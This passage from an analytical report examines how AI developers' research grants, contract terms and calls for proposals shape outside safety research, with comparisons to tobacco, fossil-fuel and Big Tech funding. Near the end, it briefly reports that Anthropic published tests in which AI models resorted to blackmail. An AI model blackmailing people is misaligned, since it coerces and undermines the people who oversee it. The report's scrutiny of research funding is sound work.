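A fairer clause would list the grounds for termination, such as fraud or loss of ethics approval, and require notice. The funder would still pay costs that the laboratory can't cancel, such as a student's salary for the rest of the year. Most importantly, the researchers would keep the right to publish. If the study depends on the company's models, they also need a safe harbor.

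Terms outside the main agreement can also bind researchers. Anyone who signs up for OpenAI's services for businesses and developers accepts its *Business Terms*, which incorporate its usage policies and a separate policy on sharing and publication. A professor could negotiate a good grant agreement and then click "accept" on conditions that contradict it. The California State University system avoided this problem when it bought services from OpenAI, because its contract, published as CSU (2026), voids all click-through terms. The university was a large customer rather than a grantee, so it probably had more bargaining power than a single laboratory, but OpenAI has agreed to exclude such terms in one case.

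### Terms that guarantee independence

In November 2026 OpenAI accepted much better publication terms for research on children. It signed a charter at the Paris Peace Forum and committed $2 million to the research network of an international coalition for children's rights in the age of AI. The main protections, described in OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, are that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and that the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. The French presidency's version of the charter, *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), has a section on the signatories' joint commitment to independent research and an annex on how to communicate the results.

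The two protections depend on each other. A team that controls its conclusions might be free to decide that a chatbot's age checks don't work, but parents wouldn't benefit if only the company saw the report. Publishing inconclusive results also helps, because otherwise readers may see one study that found a safeguard effective and never hear about four others that found no difference.

OpenAI's contribution will support tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. A funder could influence this work through the choice of measures, well before anyone reaches a conclusion. A questionnaire about how much teenagers learn from a chatbot, but not how well they sleep, won't reveal a sleep problem. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify who will choose the measures or own the tools. As EconoTimes points out, it also gives no timetable and doesn't name the teams or explain how they will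 divide the money. The guarantees are good, but they haven't yet been tested by an embarrassing result.

These terms are much more open than the ones OpenAI sets for its testers. Part of the difference is understandable, because a study of children using ordinary chatbots is less likely to reveal trade secrets than a test of an unreleased model. The company may also have been less able to dictate terms in a charter with many other parties. A professor negotiating alone is in a weaker position but can cite the charter as a precedent. Evaluators can likewise cite AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations.

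### Questions to ask about a draft contract

- If the results embarrass the company, can it stop or delay the paper? On what grounds, and for how long?
- Who will own the data, code and tests, and can the team use them on a competitor's models?
- Can the researchers name the funder and show people the contract from the first day?
- What will the company see before publication, and does it promise in writing not to use that material to train, tune or select models?
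- Who decides which company data the researchers can't have, and can anyone independent check that decision?
- Can the researchers criticize the company publicly and work for its rivals?
- What triggers each payment, and who decides whether it has happened?
- If the company ends the agreement tomorrow, who pays the student, and can the team still publish?
- Do the company's ordinary customer terms also apply, and which document takes priority if they conflict?

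## How calls for proposals shape what gets studied

A developer can influence researchers while they are still deciding what to propose, through the list of topics in its call for proposals. A fair contract protects researchers once they have a grant, but even the best publication terms don't prevent this earlier influence, because it doesn't require changing or suppressing results.

### From a list of topics to a field

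*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023) previewed the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team, on how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, and described it as a new research direction. The same month, OpenAI put that direction first on its list for the Superalignment Fast Grants. The company also moved more than $2 million of planned prize money into the grants.

A call can go on to change a field in five steps:

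1. The funder lists topics.
2. Researchers adapt their plans. Someone who studies how chatbots affect lonely people might propose a test of whether models flatter their users, because that is closer to "honesty", one of the Fast Grants topics.
3. Reviewers choose proposals that fit. In the 2026 joint call by Google DeepMind and several other funders, the first criterion is "Research Agenda Fit" and the second is scientific quality, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The order may not reflect their weight.
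4. The grants train students. Someone who spends a year on weak-to-strong generalization learns its methods and will probably use them in the next job.
5. Later calls cite the papers that people in the field have written. Thinking Machines Lab cites recent papers for most of its suggested topics, including one that Anthropic published on filtering dangerous material out of training data. The joint call credits three documents as its inspiration, and each came from one of the call's own funders.

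The papers in the fifth step didn't necessarily come from earlier grants, but a researcher who wants to win the next grant has good reason to read and build on them.

A call for proposals can change how much of a field works on a topic, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 doctoral students work on AI safety, 40 of them on interpretability. A developer then pays for 20 more students a year for three years, and 15 of each 20 choose interpretability because the call asks for it. The field now has 260 students, 85 of them in interpretability, raising the topic's share from 20 to 33 percent. This could happen even if every student published honest work that nobody at the company had read in advance.

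### What four calls ask for

The table compares the main topics in two OpenAI calls and two pooled funds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Safety Fund issued separate calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the Alignment Project's questions by academic discipline. A dash means the subject isn't one of a call's main topics.

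| Subject | Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | AI Safety Fund, 2024 | Alignment Project, 2025 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Evaluations and testbeds | Tests of agents and of biological and cyber risks | Benchmarks | Safety evaluation |
| Attack and misuse | Adversarial robustness | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content | Worst-case prompts, within learning theory | Robustness, severe misuse |
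| Supervising capable models | Scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization | – | Scalable oversight, AI control | Oversight of AI agents |
| How models learn and reason | Interpretability, honesty, faithful reasoning | – | Learning theory | – |
| Ethics and privacy | – | – | – | Both |
| The developer's own conduct | – | – | – | – |
| Limits on development | – | – | – | – |
| Harms tied to the business model | – | – | – | – |

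All four calls are for ways to test models and protect them from attack or misuse. The AI Safety Fund asks for technical research that evaluates risks and develops safety measures in both its *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* and its *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, which differ mainly in the kind of risk.

This overlap doesn't prove that developers set the agenda. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy, has asked for similar work, including stress tests of current alignment methods and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The funders may agree about what matters. They may also be listening to the same people, since industry experts helped inform *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), an agenda from another philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences.

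Administrators also influence what gets studied, even when they work for a government. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated. It also acknowledged that it covered some topics in more detail because its own teams or their collaborators had worked on them, which is why so many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight. It referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for further ideas. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are developers, and Anthropic is also one of the project's funders.

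#### The missing subjects

The last three rows of the table leave out many questions that researchers could study:

- Does a developer follow its own safety policy when a competitor is about to release a better model?
- At what level of ability should a company stop training a model, and how could outsiders verify that it had stopped?
- Does a chatbot earn more money if it encourages people to keep talking, and are those people worse off?

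UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the Alignment Project, invites economists to study how incentives affect AI agents. Economists could use many of the same tools to study the companies that build the agents, but the project funds work on risks from misaligned AI systems, so a study of a company's incentives would probably fall outside its scope.

Developers include some of these subjects in their other programs. Anthropic suggests that applicants for its wellbeing grants test whether a model prolongs conversations against the user's interests, which is close to the third question. All four calls in the table also accept some topics they don't list. A researcher could therefore apply to OpenAI's fellowship, which lists ethics, with a study of a developer's conduct, but would have to guess whether the reviewers wanted it.

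The joint call is clearer about what it won't fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation rules out technical work on unequal access to AI agents and the concentration of power, which it treats as a separate agenda, and policy work with no technical element. Some limits are to be expected, since a $10 million call can't cover everything and this one's rules also prohibit lobbying. But if every funder leaves the concentration of power to others, researchers who want to study it will struggle to find money.

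### Evidence on industry funding and the direction of research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* analyzes about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using their acknowledgements to identify who funded them. The share with industry funding grew from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

| | Industry funding | Public or nonprofit funding | No funding acknowledged |
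|---|---|---|---|
| Median citations received | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of the work cited | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |
| Share of citations that go to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

The difference in citations is large. The study also reports that 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with public or nonprofit funding, but this comparison is less reliable than the medians. The percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers each have at least 570 citations, so the threshold for counting as highly cited tends to be higher in a larger group. It was 570 citations for industry-funded papers and 893 for papers with public or nonprofit funding.

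The evidence for a narrower outlook is weaker. The work cited by industry-funded papers is about three months newer than the work cited by papers that acknowledge no funding. Industry-funded papers also cite one another about 2 percentage points more than average. But papers in the other two groups cite their own group at rates even further above average, so this is poor evidence that company money makes researchers unusually insular.

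These figures don't show that the money caused the difference. A company may choose researchers whose papers would have been influential anyway, or its support may pay for computing that makes a paper better. The data also cover all AI research and end before any of the four calls opened.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer difference in topics within safety research. The study covered 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers by subject and searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before release, while their work on bias declined.

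Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical advice or copyright. Commercial interests alone don't seem to explain this, since academics did little more of the work than companies. Academics may lack the data, because companies keep most records of how people use their models. The study sorted papers by their authors' employers, not their funders, so it can't show how a developer's grant affects what a professor studies.

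*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* uses these findings, without adding new data, to argue that industry's dominance is already affecting what safety researchers study. Its more useful point is that work on an unmet social need has to compete inside a company with projects that make money. Universities should therefore pursue such questions, it argues, but many can't afford the computing.

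Bo and colleagues argue that technical wording in calls for proposals discourages proposals for studies with human participants "before they are written", and give the Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project as examples. This is plausible, but their survey of 93 researchers didn't test it. They asked respondents about barriers such as time, money and access to participants, and found that lack of time was the biggest. Their 17 interviews do show researchers adapting to the people they depend on. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" topics they cared about while making the work look like standard AI research to an adviser.

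The interviews can reveal pressures that citation counts miss, but they can't show what the same people would have studied under a different call. Most participants came through one conference or the team's own contacts, and those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in research with people. Funding may be changing, since one interviewee who reviews grants had seen more openness to social research, and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship was open to social scientists.

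### When steering helps

Developers often learn about a problem before anyone else, because they see unreleased models and know what their customers plan to build. Google DeepMind expects that millions of AI agents from different organizations will soon negotiate and trade with one another, while most safety tests still examine one model at a time. If academics waited until such networks were common, they would have little chance to influence the design, but developers can use a call for proposals to tell them about the problem years earlier.

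A list of topics also helps people who are new to the field, much more than an open invitation to "work on AI safety" would. Like OpenAI with the Fast Grants, the UK AI Security Institute welcomed newcomers to the Alignment Project, including researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". Someone who proves theorems about computation may have no idea how to make AI safer. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives that person a problem to start with, namely when a weak system can reliably supervise a stronger one.

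Concentrating research on a few problems also has benefits. Several teams that share a test environment can compare methods and find mistakes, whereas nobody checks anyone else's results if 60 teams study 60 unrelated problems.

Outside research is often most valuable when it departs from the developer's plans. A company can assign its own staff to the problems it considers important, so an outside team may add little there and can add far more by being the first to study something the company would prefer to ignore. Developers' priorities also change. When OpenAI dissolved the team behind the Fast Grants, researchers who had adopted that team's agenda had more reason to worry about their next grant.

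To avoid funding work that companies would do themselves, reviewers for the joint call consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. This criterion should exclude ordinary product development, but it won't attract proposals that the funders would rather not see.

A funder would do better to keep the list and reserve perhaps a fifth of the budget for subjects that aren't on it. Reviewers would score those proposals without considering their fit with the agenda. The funder could publish how many unlisted proposals it received and how many it funded. If 30 percent of applicants proposed something unlisted and almost none of them were funded, future applicants would know that the invitation to propose other subjects wasn't serious.

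### How to measure steering

The Alignment Project would be a good place to test whether grants change what people study. The UK AI Security Institute turned down about 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, so there is a sizable group of teams that came close. A study could work like this:

1. Collect every shortlisted researcher's papers from the three years before the call. People who don't know who won then sort the papers by topic.
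2. Use the reviewers' scores to find the teams just above and just below the cutoff, since these teams should be of similar quality.
3. Follow both groups for five years. Record the topics of their papers and their students' theses, how often they cite the funders' work, and whether they publish anything on the missing subjects.
4. Compare how much each group changed. If the winners went from 20 to 50 percent of their papers on the call's topics, and the near misses from 20 to 30 percent, the grants moved the winners by an extra 20 percentage points.

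A single call for proposals probably has too few teams near the funding cutoff to show how much the grants influence what gets studied. With 15 teams on each side of the cutoff, and results that typically vary by 30 points from team to team, a 20-point difference between the two groups would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers would need to combine several calls. Some teams that narrowly miss the cutoff will also find money for the same topics elsewhere, which would make the grants look less influential than they are.

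The comparison would also miss an important part of the call's effect, because applicants who narrowly lost had already adapted their plans to the call and then spent weeks improving them with AISI's staff. If a mathematician switched to alignment to apply, lost, and stayed in the field anyway, the call changed that person's career without funding it, but the comparison would count this as no effect.

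A funder could measure that earlier stage with an experiment. It would randomly choose half of a large group of university departments and email them a call with a detailed list of topics, and send the other half a short invitation to propose any research on AI risks. Comparing the two sets of proposals would show how much the list matters and whether technical wording discourages studies with people, as Bo and colleagues believe. The funder would have to keep the list off its website until the deadline so that the other group didn't see it.

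Researchers could also track what newcomers learn. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects offered by four fellowships, including MATS, and labeled each by theme. Repeating this every year could show whether the themes shifted after a large call for proposals, though a new discovery or model might also cause a shift.

The main obstacle is the lack of access to the scores. An outsider can find the Alignment Project's winners on a public list but can't identify the teams that narrowly lost. AISI could share that information in confidence, and doing so would be easiest soon, before the 60 funded teams have published much of their work.

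## Industry-funded research on product harms in tobacco, fossil fuels and Big Tech

AI developers have paid for outside safety research for only a few years, too short a time to show how their money affects what researchers conclude. Tobacco companies paid for research on smoking and health for more than four decades, and lawsuits later made their files public. Oil and technology companies have also funded university work on questions that affect their profits, though outsiders know less about how they did it.

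### Tobacco

By 1950, doctors had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill had convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. If the industry funded research and gave skeptics a larger audience, the link between smoking and disease would keep looking controversial. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

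The committee's published rules would look respectable today. A board of scientists chose the grantees, and the committee promised them "complete scientific freedom" and said it would not try to influence their projects. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, a wiki page very critical of the industry, calls this partly true but misleading. If the board picked only scientists who were friendly to the industry and needed more grants, nobody had to interfere later. The companies' lawyers also bypassed the board by handling "Special Project" grants themselves.

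Internal documents confirm that lawyers helped choose the outside research that the tobacco industry funded, in sharp contrast to the industry's public description of how it reviewed projects. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) draws on papers from Brown and Williamson and British American Tobacco, some of which came from an anonymous source. The European Environment Agency points out in a chapter on tobacco that companies that resist regulation often want to influence lawsuits as well as policy. A lawyer who expects to face sick smokers in court has reason to choose research for how its findings would sound to a jury rather than for its medical value.

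Much of the tobacco industry's research funding went to studies of other causes of disease. For example, companies promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but this work also helped the industry argue that something other than cigarettes was to blame.

The industry did the same with secondhand smoke. In the 1990s Philip Morris cited studies that attributed children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking. The Center for Indoor Air Research, another industry body, then funded research that played down the harm of smoke to people in inner-city housing, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*. Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley (2019) note in *Mechanisms of influence* that the industry also paid for studies of whether tobacco control policies work.

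Many scientists who took tobacco money saw nothing wrong with it. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, in *Science*, reports on interviews with scores of researchers on both sides. Defenders said that the grants supported good, peer-reviewed work without conditions, and that young scientists needed them because federal grants were scarce. Critics replied that the industry could use even an independent researcher to suggest that scientists still doubted the dangers of smoking. Both sides could be right, because the industry benefited from having respectable scientists as grantees, whatever they found.

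A 1998 legal settlement dissolved three tobacco industry bodies: the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute. A 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

Litigation also released more than 70 million pages of internal tobacco industry documents, according to *The 'snowball effect'*, a paper on alcohol industry funding. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* argues that researchers can explain how the industry shaped its science only because they have these files. Without them, historians would have only the board's promise of scientific freedom and a list of grants to real scientists, which is roughly what outsiders can see of most industry funding today.

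### Measuring the funding effect

Industry-funded studies reach conclusions that suit the funder more often than other studies do, a pattern called the funding effect. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, researchers have found this effect in many fields, and differences in study quality don't explain it.

The largest effect comes from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence on secondhand smoke. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). After adjustment for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review, industry ties multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion by 88. Even the low end of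 the plausible range, which runs from about 16 to 477, is a large effect. The range is wide because only two of the industry-linked reviews reached the opposite conclusion.

Reviews probably show the effect at its strongest, because whoever writes a review has a lot of room for judgment in deciding which studies to trust. The comparison also can't separate the effect of money on authors from the industry's choice of authors who already agreed with it.

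The gap is smaller in medical research. In a review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The estimate for findings about harm, which are closest to safety research, was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

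A company can get a more favorable result without falsifying anything. A 2006 overview, described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be flawless and still not show whether a competitor's drug works better, which is what patients most need to know. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* reports a bias even after researchers control for faults in the methods. The choice of question helps explain that bias, and incomplete reporting can also contribute.

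Funding can also affect which questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of this effect. In the 19 that compared research topics by sponsor, industry tended to favor work on things companies could sell. The review has no single number comparable to Cochrane's because its studies measured very different things. In a separate study by Fabbri's group, 40 percent of the food industry projects examined dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, and 10 percent dealt with highly processed food.

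The evidence that industry influences research agendas is weaker than the evidence that it influences conclusions. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* reports that some studies found that ties with industry skewed academic agendas, while others found no significant skew. Many of these studies relied on surveys or interviews, and researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

### How honest studies can add up to a biased literature

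Industrial selection can bias a literature without any dishonesty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding made many of those scientists prominent, which gave their methods more influence.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a product is harmful and 20 laboratories study it. Ten use a method that detects the harm in 80 percent of studies, and the other ten use a method that detects it in 30 percent. A company then pays the second group to do three studies each instead of one.

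| | Studies with the sensitive method | Studies with the less sensitive method | Share of all studies that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 10, of which 8 find harm | 10, of which 3 find harm | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| After the funding | 10, of which 8 find harm | 30, of which 9 find harm | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |

The product is as dangerous as before, and every laboratory reports exactly what it found, but a reader who counts papers now sees that most found no harm. A careful reviewer would give more weight to the sensitive method, but by then many reviewers may come from the laboratories that grew.

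Choosing which topics to fund has a similar effect. Even if every project the food industry funded were sound, a journalist who relied on them to explain obesity would find four times as much about exercise as about processed food.

A company can also publish its own research selectively. Meta has published research showing that Facebook helps people through grief and encourages them to vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that these findings may be true, but say they know of no published work by the company on its failed or counterproductive measures against hate speech.

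### Fossil fuels

Oil and gas companies have mostly worked through universities. They sponsor research centers and academic posts, advise on courses and sit on governing boards, according to Silicon Republic's *Fossil-fuel funding of universities threatens climate action, new study finds*, a report on a 2024 review of the subject. According to Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy*, the reviewers went through thousands of articles on industry funding from the previous two decades and found only a handful about oil and gas. Claims about how the money affects climate research therefore rest on few studies.

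The best known of these studies is *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022). Gas companies have promoted natural gas as a cleaner step between coal and renewable energy, but it is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. A university report that treats gas favorably is therefore useful to the industry. The researchers took 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned energy sources from the reports of 26 energy centers in the United States, Britain and Canada, and ran them through VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text is.

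Centers that depended heavily on fossil fuel money wrote more positively about gas than about wind or hydro power. They were as positive about gas as industry groups whose purpose is to promote it. Centers with less fossil fuel money wrote more positively about solar and hydro than about gas. The centers that depended heavily on fossil fuel money also wrote more positively when they named a company that funded them.

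Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, argue that the scores don't measure opinions about gas. VADER rates the whole sentence, so "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" gets a positive score. They asked ChatGPT to judge the attitude to gas in 1,556 passages from Columbia University's energy center. VADER had marked 68 percent as positive, while ChatGPT marked 24 percent as positive and 65 percent neutral. About a third of the passages were headings, footnotes or columns of text run together, rather than sentences. The highest-scoring passage was jumbled text about Middle East peace and shipping that also mentioned gas prices.

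They also object to the comparison because Columbia's center writes about geopolitics and energy markets, while many of the less dependent centers concentrate on climate change and sustainability, so their reports would discuss gas differently regardless of who funded them. The results for oil went the other way, with the less dependent centers sounding more favorable. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that funding shapes the reports, because most of the companies earn far more from oil than from gas.

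Bordoff belongs to the Columbia center, one of three that Almond, Du and Papp name as recipients of particularly large industry donations, so the critics also have an interest in the answer. Their ChatGPT test covers only that center, so it can't show whether the center is more favorable to gas than the others. A program that made the same mistakes for every center could still detect a real difference between them. But the mistakes probably vary by subject, because reports on energy security use many words like "alliance" and "stability" that sound positive but have nothing to do with gas.

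The study is therefore weak evidence of a funding effect. A better test would have people rate passages on the same subject from all 26 centers without knowing which center each came from.

The study's finding on disclosure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on VADER. Only 23 percent of the reports published by the centers at MIT, Columbia and Stanford from 2009 to 2020 acknowledged a funder. A legislator reading one of the others would have had to look elsewhere to find out whether an oil company had supported the center.

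Geoffrey Supran, who has studied ExxonMobil's climate predictions, told Inside Climate News in *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia* that a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily imply bias. But his own early contact with the industry was entirely positive, and his view changed only after he paid attention to the companies' political activity. People who feel well treated by a funder may want to return the favor without being asked.

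### Big Tech

Technology companies give academics grants and fellowships, much as AI developers do. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand recipients of its open awards, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched a publication database and found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Some recipients may have published nothing relevant, so the gap isn't a measure of concealment, but a thousand academics would normally produce many more than 472 papers. In several cases, authors named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think most of these authors simply didn't consider the money important.

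#### Control of the data

Social media companies have more control over research into their products than tobacco companies had, because they own most of the records of what people see and do on their platforms. Tobacco companies could not stop an epidemiologist from following a group of smokers for 20 years. In the mid-2010s, many social media companies let researchers collect data through their programming interfaces, but they restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow what spread on its platforms, and X told some academics to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month.

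Data-sharing arrangements have had problems too. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data program with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. After they had produced several papers, the data turned out to omit nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate. But nobody outside the company could check the data against another source, so the error damaged those papers as much as deliberate omission would have.

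Limits on data can also keep a study from examining the most likely harm. In a current project between Meta and the Center for Open Science, four laboratories will receive data on teenage users but may not ask what posts those teenagers saw. Meta's own research found that posts close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The four laboratories can't look for harm from such posts.

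#### The 2020 election studies

Around the 2020 US election, Meta and a team of academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. For example, they changed what appeared in some people's feeds and had others stop using the platforms for a while. In one of the resulting papers, they report that reshared posts spread political news but "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

Meta approved every design, and the teams registered their plans publicly in advance so that nobody could hide an unwelcome result, but that protection was incomplete. One paper disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. It later emerged that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content during the study. A change to someone's feed probably makes less difference when the platform has less harmful content than usual. Meta had a good reason to act during a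 tense election, but the papers didn't mention the measures when they came out, so reviewers and readers couldn't allow for them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to the statistics. In one experiment, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. If leaving had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1.5 percent of the time, which is below the usual 5 percent limit for significance. But the experimenters had tested many outcomes, which makes false alarms more likely. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to 7.6 percent, and they reported no significant effect.

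The correction is standard practice, and many statisticians would have criticized the team for leaving it out. The stronger complaint is that Meta's researchers used a looser standard in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, where they accepted results with up to a 10 percent probability of arising by chance. A company that applies a looser standard to benefits than to harms will find more benefits, even if it can defend each choice separately.

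#### Whether Big Tech resembles Big Tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that technology companies, like tobacco companies, use research funding for four purposes: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find receptive academics they can use. It calls on universities to discuss whether accepting the money is appropriate, and on what conditions, but doesn't call for a ban.

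The comparison with tobacco helps identify channels of influence, but it is much weaker as evidence of motive. Internal documents show what tobacco companies wanted from their grants. A technology company that funds professors to get new ideas and future employees would look much the same from outside as one that wants to blunt criticism. Leaked documents show that Meta's staff found harm to teenagers that the company hadn't disclosed, and four employees told Congress that it had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta said that any deletions of data would have been to protect minors' privacy. But these cases concern the company's own research and are little evidence of why it gives grants to outsiders.

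Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, while search engines and social networks have large benefits as well as harms, so a company-funded study that finds a benefit may well be correct. Academics also need technology companies' data, whereas medical researchers could have studied smoking without the tobacco industry's help.

### The Health Effects Institute

American carmakers and their regulator found a way to pay for research together that both could accept. In the 1970s they disagreed about the health science behind new limits on vehicle emissions. With support from both sides, the Health Effects Institute started in 1980 as an independent nonprofit. Its president at the time, Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, described the main protections to Congress:

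- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and industry provide joint and balanced core funding.
- Both must agree on the members of the board, which can't include current employees of a sponsor.
- One committee of scientists designs the research program, runs open competitions for grants and oversees the work. A separate committee, which has had no part in a study, reviews the results.
- The institute publishes all results, including those that find no effect, along with the reviewers' commentary. Its contracts let it obtain the underlying data.
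- It takes no position on policy.

People who choose a project and supervise it for three years naturally want it to succeed, even if they have no connection to a carmaker. Balanced funding can't remove this bias, so a separate committee reviews the research.

The institute bars only people with a real and current conflict of interest, because Greenbaum argued that excluding everyone who has worked with industry would disqualify some of the best experts. It also tries to recruit scientists from outside the usual field.

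#### How it has fared

The institute started slowly. In 1986 *Air Quality Standards*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the institute had finished only four of its 49 projects, which had an estimated total cost of $15 million. By 2012 it had funded more than 250 studies.

The Health Effects Institute's most convincing success was checking other researchers' work. In 1997 the EPA based new limits on fine particles in the air on two large studies that linked the particles to earlier death. Industry groups and some lawmakers doubted the results. The institute reanalyzed both studies and confirmed the original findings in 2000, according to its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). Carmakers were paying a large part of its budget at the time, and the result supported stricter pollution rules. A result that goes against a major funder's interest is much better evidence of impartiality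 than an institution's description of its own rules, though one case can't prove that the institution is impartial.

The balance between the funders has since become less secure.

| Year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the air pollution program | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
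| Net assets at the end of the year | $8.37 million | $5.88 million |

If all the industry money supports the air pollution program, the EPA's share of the two funders' combined payments to that program fell from 45 to 30 percent in a year. The institute gave no reason for the drop. The EPA still paid more than industry if the energy contracts are counted, but money for a study of oil and gas wells doesn't offset carmakers' influence over research on exhaust fumes.

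The Health Effects Institute's future funding also depends on politics. In July 2025 the EPA confirmed plans to dissolve its Office of Research and Development (Reilly, 2025, *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*), which the institute's *HEI Sponsors* page lists as a supporter. The institute's rules protect it well from a carmaker that dislikes a finding, but less well from a government that loses interest in the research. If the government stopped funding it, industry would become the dominant funder without having done anything.

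### Which lessons apply to AI developers

AI developers select researchers and topics in almost the same way, choosing grantees who fit their research agendas. The promise of "complete scientific freedom" is also a reason to read a developer's grant announcement with caution, because readers can learn little from a good publication rule about who got the money and why.

AI researchers can at least test a released model through an ordinary account, but they depend on the company for records of how people use it, so the problem with Social Science One could easily recur. For example, a team that receives only summaries of conversations may not notice that a whole group of users is missing from the data.

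The clearest difference is that AI developers warn the public about their own technology. Tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous, and Exxon kept accurate predictions of global warming to itself in the late 1970s. But OpenAI opened its call for Superalignment research by explaining that nobody knew how to control systems much more capable than people, and Anthropic published tests in which its own model and its competitors' models resorted to blackmail.

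These warnings are evidence of a difference in motive, but they don't cover every kind of harm. Investors can also take a warning about future superhuman systems as a sign that the company expects to build something extremely powerful. Admitting that the current product makes some teenagers ill is riskier, because the admission could be used against the company in court. A developer can therefore be open about the dangers of future systems while being defensive about the harms of its current products.

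Developers also have more to gain than tobacco companies did from research that finds harms in their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that asbestos and oil companies kept quiet about harms they had no profitable way to fix. If an outside researcher finds a new jailbreak, the developer can usually block it and sell a better product. The pressure to ignore a harm should be strongest where the remedy is to delay a release, stop training a model or have people use a chatbot less. The subjects missing from developers' main calls for proposals are close to these cases.

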